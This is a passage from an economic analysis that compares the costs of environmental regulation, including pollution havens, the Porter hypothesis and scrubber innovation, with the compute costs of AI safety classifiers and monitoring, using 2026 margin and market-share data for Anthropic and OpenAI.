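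This is the clearest case of a pollution haven effect in these studies, but the conditions for it were unusually favourable. The rule changed suddenly and by a lot, and Mexico did not adopt a similar one. Mexico also already had a recycling industry, so batteries could be sent to plants there without American recyclers having to move their own.

### Europe's carbon market and the firms that might leave

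The European Union's carbon market could have had a similar effect, since most of the world had no comparable carbon price. Economists call it carbon leakage when emissions move abroad because one place makes them more expensive. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for leakage in both the value of traded goods and the carbon emitted to make them. They tried four measures of how strict the policy was and found no evidence of leakage.

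Cheap and free permits are a likely reason for this finding, as in the studies of European firms' profits and jobs. *A positive trade-off* (Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis, 2024) describes how governments also gave out free permits according to each sector's risk of relocating. The scheme therefore cost firms least in many of the sectors it was most likely to drive out. Permit prices have risen considerably since 2018 and free permits have become scarcer, so the finding may no longer hold.

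Governments were not very good at identifying the firms that might leave. In *Industry compensation under relocation risk*, Martin, Muuls and colleagues (2014) used firms' own reports of how likely they were to move. They argued that a government should give each free permit to the firm where it would most reduce the expected damage from relocation. A permit that might keep one firm in the country is wasted on a cement works that would stay anyway.

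The actual rules gave free permits to industries that emitted a lot of carbon and faced foreign competition. Martin and colleagues found that distributing the permits better could have cut the total risk of job losses by more than half at no extra cost. In their working paper, they estimated the overcompensation at €6.7 billion a year. Firms that hope for free permits have a reason to exaggerate how willing they are to leave, so their answers may overstate the risk. The answers still suggest that the risk varied widely among firms facing the same carbon price, and that heavy emissions did not predict it well.

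### Industries that can move and industries that can't

These results are easier to reconcile if the response to a cost depends on how easily an industry can relocate. Ederington, Levinson and Minier tested this in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, using data on 382 American manufacturing industries between 1978 and 1992. Across all of them, a 20 percent increase in an industry's pollution costs was associated with an increase of less than 1 percent in its net imports, and that estimate was not statistically significant.

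They then measured three things that might keep an industry in place:

- the cost of shipping its product
- the value of its buildings and other structures relative to its sales
- how far its plants cluster together, which may show that firms benefit from being near one another

The estimated effect of pollution costs on net imports varied greatly with how easily an industry could move, as the table shows. Cement production is hard to relocate because cement is expensive to ship and its plants are costly. Book publishing, by contrast, had some of the lowest plant costs. The table gives pollution costs as a share of spending on materials, and net imports as a share of American shipments.

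| Industry | Increase in net imports when pollution costs rise by 1 percentage point | Increase in net imports when pollution costs rise by 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to move (least mobile fifth on all three measures) | 0.2 points | 0.8% |
| Middling | 0.96 points | About 4% |
| Easy to move (most mobile fifth on all three measures) | 1.5 points | 6.4% |

The dirtiest industries tend to be hard to move. They seemed to respond less to each added point of cost than clean industries did, but most of that difference disappeared once Ederington and colleagues accounted for how easily each industry could move. An average over all industries therefore hides the effect of costs on where firms produce, because the firms that would gain most from leaving are often the least able to.

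This weakens the explanation that pollution costs were too small to matter. If the responses in the table hold for larger increases, a 1-point cost increase in an easily moved industry raises net imports by 1.5 points, while a 5-point increase in a hard-to-move industry raises them by only 1 point. The size of the cost still matters, but it doesn't predict the damage well unless we also know how easily the industry can move.

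Ederington and colleagues' results were sensitive to outliers, and they excluded eight of their 3,826 observations, at least some of which looked like data errors. When they included all three measures together, only plant costs had a statistically significant effect, so the evidence about shipping and clustering is weaker. They also found that pollution costs raised net imports from developing countries but not from other rich countries. This is hard to reconcile with Levinson and Taylor's Canadian result, or with Hanna's finding that regulated firms did not favour developing countries. It is therefore less certain where production goes than whether mobile industries respond to pollution costs.

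### What can move in AI

Ederington and colleagues thought the same reasoning would apply to any regulation, and suggested testing it on labour rules or health and safety standards. Their evidence comes from factories and physical goods, so extending their reasoning to AI is an inference.

A data centre, like a cement works, is hard to move. Most of its value is in the building, power connection and chips, and its owner can't recover much of that by leaving. The owner could ship the chips, but would need another site with enough power, and export controls restrict where the most advanced chips can go. Plant cost was the measure that mattered most in the manufacturing study, so this similarity is the strongest part of the comparison.

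Unlike cement, the answers a data centre produces cost almost nothing to send to another continent, and the distance usually adds a fraction of a second. A careful developer can therefore lose business without any AI company relocating, because customers can send their queries to computers that already exist elsewhere, much as the batteries went to existing plants in Mexico.

Switching suppliers still takes some work, and a customer will do it only if it saves enough. Consider a business that spends $100,000 a year on AI, and suppose its supplier adds safeguards and passes on their whole cost. Using the two invented firms from earlier, its annual bill rises by these amounts:

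| Supplier | 1% safety overhead | 20% safety overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with a 70% margin | $300 | $6,000 |
| Host with a 15% margin | $850 | $17,000 |

To switch from a closed model, the business has to rewrite its prompts for a different model and test the results. If that took $5,000 of its engineers' time, it would not switch to save $300 a year, but it might switch to save $6,000 a year, provided the other model was as good. If it uses an open-weight model, it can get the same model from another host, perhaps for a few hundred dollars' work, so even the $850 could be worth saving.

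Hosting open-weight models is therefore the part of AI most like an easily moved industry, especially since a host can rent chips instead of buying them. If one country required hosts to run heavy safeguards, customers could send their queries to a host elsewhere or run the model on their own machines.

Some customers can't use many of the cheap hosts, because a hospital or bank may have to keep its data in a particular country or use only suppliers its lawyers have approved. But rules about where data can go don't tie the customer to one developer. They could push it towards running an open-weight model on its own computers, where the data stays on site and the customer decides which safeguards run.

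Customers are less likely to leave the best closed models, because those who need such a model can't get it from a host that has removed the classifiers. A developer loses this protection as rival models catch up, even if safety costs stay the same.

Laboratories have little reason to move. Researchers, investors and suppliers cluster in a few places, and a laboratory that left alone would lose those connections, even if the whole industry might do just as well elsewhere. More importantly, moving would often not remove the cost. A developer that runs classifiers voluntarily can turn them off without leaving the country. If the law requires them, it may apply to any model sold in the country, wherever the developer is based, whereas air rules applied where a factory stood. A laboratory that moved abroad would then still have to comply to keep its customers at home.

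New data centres are the main exception. AI companies are building them quickly, and Becker and Henderson's results suggest that rules affect where new plants are built, even though old ones rarely move. A country that applied safety rules to all computing on its territory, including work for foreign customers, could lose some future construction. If the overhead were about 1 percent, differences in electricity prices would probably matter more, but an overhead of 20 percent could affect where companies build.

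Production is thus more likely to relocate because customers change supplier, but we can still only guess how many would. On OpenRouter, a host that raised its price by 10 percent lost only about 11 percent of its usage in the short run, but that estimate covers price changes of every kind. A better test would be to follow a host that added a classifier to an open-weight model and raised its price to pay for it, and count how many queries moved to other hosts of the same model over the following year.

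## Did those costs spur innovation, and did it pay for them?

Those costs spurred some innovation, but the savings seem to have covered only a small part of them. American industries did slightly more research after their pollution-control spending rose, and European firms in the carbon market filed more patents for low-carbon technology, but neither result shows that the firms gained more than they spent. Innovation did more to make pollution control itself cheaper, as it did at power stations. AI safeguards are also more likely to get cheaper than to pay for themselves, because even a cheaper classifier costs something and does little for the customer.

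### The $10 bill on the ground

The Porter hypothesis is that well-designed environmental rules spur innovation that can offset the rules' cost. People had argued since the 1800s that pollution controls could push businesses to waste less, according to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013). Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, brought the idea into mainstream debate with a short essay in 1991. Business people liked it, but many economists disliked it.

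Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, made the full case that environmental rules can benefit the firms they apply to. They thought it unrealistic to assume, as the standard analysis does, that a firm already makes its product as cheaply as it can, so that a new rule can only raise its costs. Managers have limited attention and poor information, and pollution often consists of material that the firm paid for and failed to use. A rule makes managers look at that waste, and fixing it sometimes saves money.

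Dow Chemical, for example, had to close some ponds where it evaporated wastewater. It redesigned its process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year. Raytheon, an electronics maker, had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought they could not eliminate the chemicals completely, but they found a reusable cleaner that cost less to run and improved the average quality of the boards.

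A firm can also respond to a rule by getting better at treating pollution it has already made. That makes the rule cheaper to obey, but only a better product or process, like Dow's, can leave the firm richer than before the rule. Similarly, a more efficient classifier makes safety cheaper, but a check that catches an AI agent's mistakes also improves the product, as Dow's redesign did.

Porter and van der Linde even thought that a strict rule could cost firms less than a mild one. A firm can meet a mild rule by adding a filter, which saves no money, but a strict rule may force it to rethink the whole process and could lead to savings.

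One objection is that Dow could have made its $2.4 million a year without being told to. Economists often argue that firms will already have taken any easy profits. Porter and van der Linde answered with Green Lights, a programme in which the EPA advised firms on saving electricity. Nearly 80 percent of the lighting upgrades that firms reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not made them before they joined. This is fairly good evidence that firms overlook savings, but it doesn't show that they need a rule to find them, because Green Lights was voluntary and worked mainly through advice.

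### How large were the savings?

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied to Porter and van der Linde in the same issue of the journal, in *Tightening Environmental Standards*. They accepted that some firms had gained from environmental rules but argued that these were special cases, and that the savings were minuscule next to the cost of pollution control. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarises their evidence. They wrote that with hundreds of thousands of regulated firms in the United States, it would be hard not to find a few that had benefited. Officials at Dow and three other companies on Porter and van der Linde's list each said that environmental protection was a significant net cost, despite some savings. For the country as a whole, the Commerce Department put 1992 spending on pollution control at $102 billion and the savings at less than $2 billion.

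The savings figure is probably too low. A firm that redesigns a process may not attribute the savings to an environmental rule, just as it may not record all the costs. Porter and van der Linde describe a chemical producer that thought it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. A firm that knows so little about its waste can't know much about its savings. Even so, the true savings would have to be more than 50 times the official figure to cover the cost.

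Porter and van der Linde had some evidence beyond single companies. INFORM, an environmental research group, studied 181 changes that 29 chemical plants made to reduce waste, and only one raised costs. But the plants had chosen to make these changes, so it is not surprising that nearly all the changes paid for themselves. A fair test would also count the rules that plants could meet only at a loss. The plants also cited waste disposal costs more often than regulation as a reason for the changes, although strict rules can raise those costs.

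A hypothetical example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a rule requires a firm to cut its pollution, and a filter would do this for $50,000 a year. A new process would also do it, costing $100,000 a year but saving $80,000 in materials. Without the rule, the firm is right to ignore the new process, which would lose it $20,000 a year. With the rule, the new process is the better choice, because its net cost is $20,000 a year instead of the filter's $50,000. The rule has caused an innovation that cuts the cost of compliance by 60 percent, but the firm is still $20,000 a year worse off than it would be without the rule.

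The firm would gain only if the new process saved more than $100,000 in materials, which would mean it had been missing a chance to profit before the rule. Porter and van der Linde thought this was common, while Palmer and colleagues doubted that it happens often. Under either view, a cost forecast is too high if it assumes that every firm will buy the filter.

A firm can have understandable reasons to miss a profit, and *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2007) lists several that other economists have proposed. Rivals may copy a discovery, so no firm wants to pay for the research. Or managers may know things about the business that its owners don't, and avoid changes the owners would want. If copying is the problem, a rule that applies to every firm could help, because each then has to do research and can learn from the others. A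 firm that takes on the cost alone gets much less of this benefit, since its rivals have little reason to do the research.

### More research, but not clearly more profit

Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, pointed out that people used the Porter hypothesis to mean different things. The weak claim is that environmental rules lead to more innovation of some kind. The strong claim is that the innovation is worth more to firms than the rules cost them. In the filter example, the weak claim is true and the strong one is false. Jaffe and Palmer also described a narrow claim, that rules spur innovation when they set a goal and let firms choose the method, but not when they prescribe the method.

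Jaffe and Palmer compared pollution-control investment in 24 American manufacturing industries with the industries' research spending between 1975 and 1991. Industries that invested heavily in pollution control did less research than others, mostly because high-tech industries tend to be clean. When Jaffe and Palmer compared each industry only with itself over time, they found that a 10 percent rise in pollution-control investment was followed by research spending about 1.5 percent higher the next year.

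That effect is small, and it varied widely across industries. A third of the industries showed a clear increase in research in both versions of the analysis, while makers of fabricated metal products showed a clear decrease in both. Jaffe and Palmer also counted successful patent applications and found no effect, possibly because they could not reliably tell which industry had produced a patent. If a paper mill buys cleaner machinery, for instance, the machinery's maker may hold the patent.

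The study supports the weak claim only for research spending and provides no evidence for or against the strong one. Jaffe and Palmer acknowledged that the added research could have been a creative response to the rules or just an expensive diversion from better projects.

*Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) made a cleaner comparison. The European carbon market has size limits for plants, so two firms with similar resources and records of invention can face different rules if one owns a few large plants and the other many small ones. The study matched 3,428 regulated firms with similar unregulated ones and compared their patents before and after the market opened in 2005.

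In the market's first five years, the matched firms filed 36.2 percent more low-carbon patents than they otherwise would have. Across all of the roughly 5,500 regulated firms in the data, the estimated increase was 9.1 percent. Patents for other technologies also rose very slightly, which is evidence against the worry that firms simply move their inventors from other technologies to low-carbon ones. Of all the evidence in these studies, this best supports the weak claim.

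The carbon market raised overall low-carbon patenting at the European Patent Office by less than 1 percent, because regulated firms hold only a small share of patents. It accounted for about 2 percent of the surge in such patents after 2005. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also found no convincing sign that the carbon market had affected 12,000 other firms that probably sold technology to the regulated ones or bought it from them.

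Patents don't show whether anyone made money. Later research found that regulated firms' revenue grew relative to that of similar firms, but cheap and free permits are at least as good an explanation as the strong claim for why the market didn't harm them.

Lanoie and colleagues tried to trace the effects of environmental rules through research and pollution to profit. They used a 2003 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, of about 4,200 factories in the United States, Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Hungary and Norway. Managers reported how strict their environmental rules were, what they spent on environmental research, how their pollution had changed and how the business was doing. In a 2007 working paper, the researchers found strong support for the weak claim and qualified support for the narrow and strong claims.

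Lanoie and colleagues describe another analysis of the same survey, which found that factories with better environmental performance did better commercially, but that strict rules still hurt commercial performance. This probably means that innovation recovered some of the cost of the rules but not all of it. The survey relied on managers' own judgments, and only about a quarter of those who received it replied. Managers of struggling factories may be quicker to call the rules strict, which would make strict rules look more harmful than they are.

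The evidence for the narrow claim is no stronger. Two other studies of the survey disagree. One found no difference between types of rule, while the other found that environmental taxes encouraged research and that rules requiring particular technology discouraged it.

IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions*, a review of the research, concludes that productivity tends to fall at regulated factories. If the strong claim were generally true, it should have risen. American factories under strict air rules also lost productivity, and the apparent gain at the Los Angeles refineries is too uncertain to outweigh this evidence.

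### What scrubber inventors worked on

Pollution control can become cheaper without paying for itself. Power-station scrubbers are a good case to study because US rules on them changed in 1990.

Before then, many new power stations had to install a scrubber that removed a set share of the sulphur, such as 70 or 90 percent. A utility gained nothing by removing more, but it saved money if the scrubber was cheaper to run. Inventions patented before 1990 therefore lowered the operating cost of scrubbers but had no effect on how much sulphur they removed.

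The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 replaced this approach with a market in permits, which opened in 1995. A utility now needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emitted and could sell any it had left over. A station that would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber would emit 10,000 with one that removes 90 percent and 5,000 with one that removes 95 percent. At $200 a permit, the better scrubber is worth an extra $1 million a year to the utility, which would have gained nothing from the same improvement under the old rule.

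Inventions patented in the 1990s lowered operating costs and increased the share of sulphur removed. The amount of invention did not rise when trading was introduced, but inventors were now working on something that utilities previously had no reason to buy.

According to Calel and Dechezleprêtre's review of earlier research, however, the improvement came only in the early years of the market, and patents for controlling sulphur dioxide fell steeply after 1995. Utilities could also comply by burning low-sulphur coal. By early estimates, scrubbers accounted for nearly half of the reduction in emissions and low-sulphur coal for the rest, and utilities relied on scrubbers less as time went on. So the market made reducing pollution cheaper partly by letting utilities avoid buying scrubbers, which gave inventors less reason to improve them.

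### How a learning curve works

A learning curve, or experience curve, describes how the cost of a technology falls as people build more of it. The usual form assumes that cost falls by the same percentage each time total installed capacity doubles. That percentage is the learning rate. If the learning rate is L, then after n doublings

cost = starting cost × (1 − L)ⁿ

Suppose utilities have fitted scrubbers to 10 gigawatts of power stations and fit them to another 10 gigawatts each year. A new scrubber initially costs $100 million, and the learning rate is 11 percent.

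| Total capacity with scrubbers | Years from the start | Cost of a new scrubber |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigawatts | 0 | $100 million |
| 20 gigawatts | 1 | $89 million |
| 40 gigawatts | 3 | $79 million |
| 80 gigawatts | 7 | $70 million |
| 160 gigawatts | 15 | $63 million |

The cost falls by $11 million in the first year and by less than $8 million over the last eight years combined. Each doubling needs twice as much construction as the one before, so with steady orders the savings come more slowly over time. If orders stop, the formula predicts no further savings.

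The result also depends heavily on the learning rate. Capacity has to grow about 9-fold to halve the cost at a rate of 20 percent, about 62-fold at 11 percent, and nearly 12,000-fold at 5 percent. Yeh and Rubin (2011), in *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models*, question whether anyone knows the right rate for a new environmental technology, or even the right shape for the curve.

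Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2004) studied experience curves for scrubbers and for equipment that removes nitrogen oxides, another power station pollutant. They looked at which inventions had reduced costs and how regulation had influenced the trend. This history matters because a curve alone can't show that building scrubbers made them cheaper. Capacity grew while engineers did research and materials improved, so some of the savings might have come anyway.

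Regulation seems to have prompted much of the research. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found that existing and expected rules on sulphur dioxide stimulated more invention than government research funding did. Utilities' experience running the equipment then led to further improvements. There was little innovation in controlling nitrogen oxides in Japan, Germany or the United States until each country had strict rules in place.

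Anthropic cut the cost of its weapons classifiers 29-fold by redesigning them, and a learning curve describes that saving poorly. If the cost fell 11 percent with each doubling of use, a 29-fold saving would require use to grow about 500-million-fold. The redesign took about a year, so AI safeguards can become cheaper much faster than scrubbers did, but another saving of that size would probably require another new design.

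### Forecasts that were too high

If innovation makes compliance cheaper, cost forecasts that ignore innovation should be too high. Porter and van der Linde gave several examples of such overestimates. Analysts expected sulphur dioxide permits to cost $300 to $600 a ton or more in the first phase of the market, but the price was $170 to $250. Pulp and paper companies estimated that one set of rules would cost them $16.40 a ton, but the actual cost was $4.00 to $5.50.

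These examples have the same weakness as the stories about Dow and Raytheon, because Porter and van der Linde chose them to make a point. An industry that opposes a rule has a reason to exaggerate what the rule will cost, so an industry forecast that turns out too high isn't evidence of innovation. Sulphur permits were cheap partly because low-sulphur coal was a good substitute for scrubbers.

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) more systematically compared existing cost estimates from before and after 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules took effect. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 of the rules and too low for 6.

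Total cost, though, is the amount of pollution removed multiplied by the cost per unit, and a forecast can be wrong about either. Suppose a regulator expects a rule to remove 100,000 tons of pollution at $200 a ton, for a total of $20 million. If firms remove only 70,000 tons at $200 a ton, the total is $14 million. The forecast was much too high because firms removed less pollution than expected, not because they found a cheaper way to remove it.

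This happened often, either because regulators misjudged how much firms would have polluted without the rule or because some firms didn't fully comply. Harrington and colleagues found that, for rules from the EPA and the workplace-safety regulator, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as they were too high. Forecasts were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. Unexpected innovation seems to be an important reason, since firms under those rules could use whatever method was cheapest.

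In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton found that only a few studies of 13 major EPA rules had information about a rule's total cost, and all had gaps in their data. There is therefore little evidence that regulation always costs less than expected, and for cost per unit the claim is probably wrong.

The same confusion could easily arise in AI. A developer that spends less on safety than it forecast may have built better checks or just run the same ones on less traffic.

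### When control became cheaper

ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a review by a Washington think tank, draws from the research 12 conditions that help regulation spur innovation, not all of which are necessary. Three are easy to see in the cases above: steady demand for pollution control, a measurable target, and suppliers who could sell an improvement.

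Inventors need to expect that people will still want a technology when it is ready. Scrubber research responded to rules that utilities expected, and scrubber patents fell once utilities had an easier way to comply. In Europe, the price of a carbon permit moved between almost nothing and €30 in the market's early years, which gave firms little reason to start long research projects. Porter and van der Linde wanted regulators to promise to keep a standard in place for about five years.

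Demand for AI safeguards is less secure in one respect, because a developer that adopts a classifier voluntarily can also drop it. But a large developer that plans to keep its classifiers has its own strong reason to make them cheaper, since the cost of running them grows with every query.

What inventors improve depends on what people measure. Utilities could measure both a scrubber's running cost and the sulphur it removed, but until 1990 they had reason to cut the cost and no reason to remove more sulphur than the law required. AI developers can measure a safeguard's compute use almost exactly, but they have a much rougher idea of how well it will stop future attackers. They could therefore cut compute by making safeguards slightly worse, without anyone noticing. Repeated testing by outside attackers is the closest AI equivalent to measuring the sulphur leaving a chimney.

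A company that sells equipment can spread its research costs over many customers, and every power station under the sulphur rules was a possible buyer of a better scrubber. Porter and van der Linde expected countries that regulated early to sell their equipment to those that followed, and they pointed to Scandinavian makers of cleaner paper machinery. But Popp, an economist who studied nitrogen oxide controls, found that power companies in countries that regulated later still bought their equipment from domestic firms. He also found that American inventors built on patents from countries that had acted earlier.

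AI has less of a market in safeguards so far, because the leading developers build many of their own. A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer can't sell it to a rival as it stands, though it could license or publish the method. A developer that handles billions of queries can recover the cost of researching cheaper safeguards from its own savings. A small host that runs other companies' models can't, so it would have to wait for someone else to sell or give it a cheap safeguard.

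## Have careful AI developers lost margin or customers so far?

There is no sign that careful AI developers have lost much margin or many customers because of safety compute. Anthropic appears to keep about 80 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute that serves its customers, and more businesses in a large American sample pay Anthropic than pay OpenAI. Price cuts and compute rented at short notice have reduced Anthropic's profit far more than safety classifiers could have. Anthropic has lost some business by being careful, but mainly because it refused certain uses and blocked harmless requests. We can't tell from market shares how much it lost, because too many other things changed in the same months.

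### What Anthropic keeps from each dollar

The best evidence on margins comes from Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026 and amended a week later. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $16.96 billion and spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. The remaining 42 percent of revenue is not the gross margin, because the compute figure includes training and research as well as answering customers.

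Downing's breakdown of the first half of the year implies that Anthropic spent under $3 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue on compute to serve customers, which left at least about 82% of revenue. Card fees, customer support and any payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude would bring the gross margin down somewhat. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a similar figure, though that figure may include different costs.

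Before Anthropic filed its S-1, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put the company's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44 percent. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion for that quarter. Even if all of that compute had gone to serving customers and none to research, 52 percent of revenue would have remained after compute costs. PitchBook's estimate was therefore very probably too low, and anyone who relied on it would have thought Anthropic much more vulnerable to safety costs than it was.

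These figures also give a rough upper limit on the cost of the classifiers. Amodei said they take close to 5 percent of inference costs in some models. Even if they took that much in every model, Anthropic would have spent at most about $150 million on them in the first half of 2026, or 0.9 percent of revenue.

Anthropic's margins fell in the third quarter, as it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended prospectus attributes this mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented on short contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The short-contract compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under long contracts. Excluding the donation charges and stock-based pay, the operating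 margin fell from 19 to 15 percent, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

A four-point fall in margin on that quarter's revenue is almost $700 million. Safety compute could explain it only if Anthropic had raised its spending on safeguards in three months by more than four times the ceiling for the whole first half. Expensive chips easily explain it, because if the short-term compute cost 25 percent more than the rest, for instance, the premium alone was $1 billion.

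The two costs are partly linked, though. A company renting chips at short notice could rent fewer if it ran no classifiers, so its savings from dropping the classifiers would depend on the price of its most expensive chips, not the average price. This raises safety costs a little in a shortage, but not from $150 million to $700 million.

These accounts are better evidence than the prospectus's warning that safety measures may slow Anthropic down. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying to look like a normal business, and so played down in the prospectus how much it was willing to pay for safety.

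### OpenAI's investors pay for now

OpenAI's 2025 accounts are less informative. They predate the company's expansion of its monitoring in August 2026, so they can't show how that expansion affected profit. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. The journalist Ed Zitron reported these figures and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

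OpenAI's loss helps explain why it could say in August that it would not charge customers for the monitoring. The Next Web reports that the company does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030. Its investors already cover its losses, and they can cover the cost of monitoring as well.

That statement referred to internal research, and the cost will be harder to absorb now that OpenAI also monitors customers' agents. But OpenAI could recover the money without raising the price of an existing model. If it launched its next model at $9.30 instead of a planned $9, customers would pay for the monitoring, but nobody outside the company could tell.

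Anthropic can also afford to absorb such costs. Its November share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An unchanged price is therefore poor evidence that safeguards are cheap, because the developer may just have patient investors. Small hosts of open-weight models usually don't have such investors.

### Barclays' $44 billion

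In September 2026, analysts at the investment bank Barclays forecast that monitoring like OpenAI's would cost the whole industry $44 billion in 2027 and $76 billion in 2028. The 2027 figure is equal to 18 percent of the $246 billion they expected AI developers to spend on compute that year, $132 billion of it on training and $114 billion on inference. They assumed that nearly every model in use by then would be more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and so would need monitoring. They therefore counted all of the inference and about $104 billion of the training, mostly reinforcement learning, as monitored compute, and estimated the cost of monitoring at 20 percent of that roughly $219 billion.

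Barclays's forecast applies the 20 percent overhead more widely than OpenAI did, to all inference at all the leading developers, including conversations in which the model only writes text. Apart from training and evaluations, OpenAI's August rules covered only inference with Astra, which was still unreleased. In September, OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers, but only for inference in which Astra used tools.

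How much this matters depends on agents' share of AI use, which is already large. Agents accounted for 80 percent of tokens on OpenRouter, the marketplace for models, by autumn 2026, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a survey of business spending on AI. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, so the share elsewhere is probably lower. Changing Barclays' other assumptions affects the total more, as the table shows. The 7 percent is what OpenAI's overhead would be if newer models and better software gave it the same threefold saving as Anthropic.

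| Assumption for 2027 | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Barclays: 20% on all monitored training and all inference | $44 billion |
| 20%, but only on the 80% of inference that involves agents | $39 billion |
| 20%, but only developers with half of the compute adopt it | $22 billion |
| Overhead falls to 7% | $15 billion |

Barclays also expected profit margins on inference to fall. Some leading developers had gross margins above 80 percent, which is consistent with Anthropic's accounts, but Barclays thought margins would move towards 65 percent in the long run as safety costs spread.

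A 20 percent safety overhead can't by itself cut a developer's margin from 80 percent to 65 percent. At an 80 percent margin, a developer spends 20 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. A 20 percent overhead raises that to 24 cents, which lowers the margin to 76 percent. For the margin to fall to 65 percent, the overhead would have to be 75 percent, which would raise serving costs to 35 cents.

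The rest of the fall would have to come from something else, most obviously lower prices. With serving costs at 24 cents, a developer that cut its price by about 31 percent would have a 65 percent margin. Prices could well fall that far, but they would fall for a developer with no safeguards too.

Only about half of the $44 billion affects gross margin, because $23 billion is for monitoring inference and the other $21 billion is for monitoring training, which is part of the research budget. The forecast is useful as an upper estimate of what OpenAI's approach would cost if everyone adopted it at today's efficiency. Because it assumes universal adoption, it is of little use for judging how a developer would fare if it monitored and its rivals didn't.

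Barclays saw a competitive risk in slower releases. It noted that trailing Western developers have usually caught up with the leading model in 35 to 40 days, and that a leader that delays a release gives them an opportunity. This risk comes from the delay itself and would remain even if monitoring used no compute.

### What falling prices do to the same margin

Price cuts already cost Anthropic more than its classifiers do. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5 percent higher, compared with a ceiling of 0.9 percent for classifiers.

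*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the average price per million tokens paid by customers of Ramp, a corporate card and expense software company, fell by 21 percent in a month. If the fall came entirely from price cuts and costs stayed the same, an 80 percent margin would drop to just under 75 percent. A 20 percent safety overhead would reduce the margin slightly less.

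Price cuts explain only part of the fall. The average also drops when customers move to smaller models or get discounts for reused text, and developers' own costs per token fall over time. But in late 2026, some models still cost businesses several times as much as others. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1, $4 for Opus 5.5 and $2 for Sonnet 5.5, according to Sacra. If Anthropic had an 80 percent margin and passed on the entire cost of a 20 percent overhead, the price of Opus 5.5 would rise from $4 to $4.16.

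Demirer and colleagues measured a short-run elasticity of 1.1 among hosts of open-weight models. At that elasticity, Anthropic would lose about 4.4 percent of its usage from that 4 percent increase, and about 0.2 percent with a 1 percent overhead. A 4.4 percent loss would matter to the company, but it would be hard to see from outside when the average price can move by a fifth in a month.

### More customers, slower growth

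Ramp also counts how many of its customers pay each AI developer. Its figures for 2026 show no exodus from Anthropic.

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | 41% | 39% |
| July | Almost 44% | About 40% |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic was narrowly ahead in May, and its lead had doubled by October. The May and July figures are from Kitson (2026), *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, and the later ones are from Kharazian.

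OpenAI's sales growth recovered, but the number of businesses paying it did not. By August, its sales to Ramp's customers were growing faster than Anthropic's. In October, spending on OpenAI's tokens rose 2.1 percent, while spending on Anthropic's rose 0.5 percent.

The two measures can give different results because many businesses pay both companies. In October, 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic, and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, which is at least half of those that paid for AI. A business that pays both can quickly move most of its work from Claude to ChatGPT, and Ramp still counts it as Anthropic's customer as long as it keeps one Claude subscription.

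Fradkin, one of Demirer's co-authors, had already found in an earlier study of OpenRouter that many apps used several models at once. He also found that some new models took usage mainly from competitors while others mainly brought in new usage, so one developer's sales can rise without reducing another's.

Spending is a better measure than customer numbers, but the top 1 percent of Ramp's customers account for 80 percent of the group's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Decisions at a few hundred technology and finance companies can therefore change the result substantially. Ramp's sample of more than 70,000 American organisations also over-represents technology companies and leaves out large corporations that use other expense systems.

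Menlo Ventures' survey of business spending on API access to models shows Anthropic much further ahead. Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27 to 31 percent and Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic and gains if people think the company is winning, so its figures deserve less weight than Ramp's. The rise in Anthropic's share is still believable, since the company's audited and unaudited accounts show revenue growing more than tenfold in a year.

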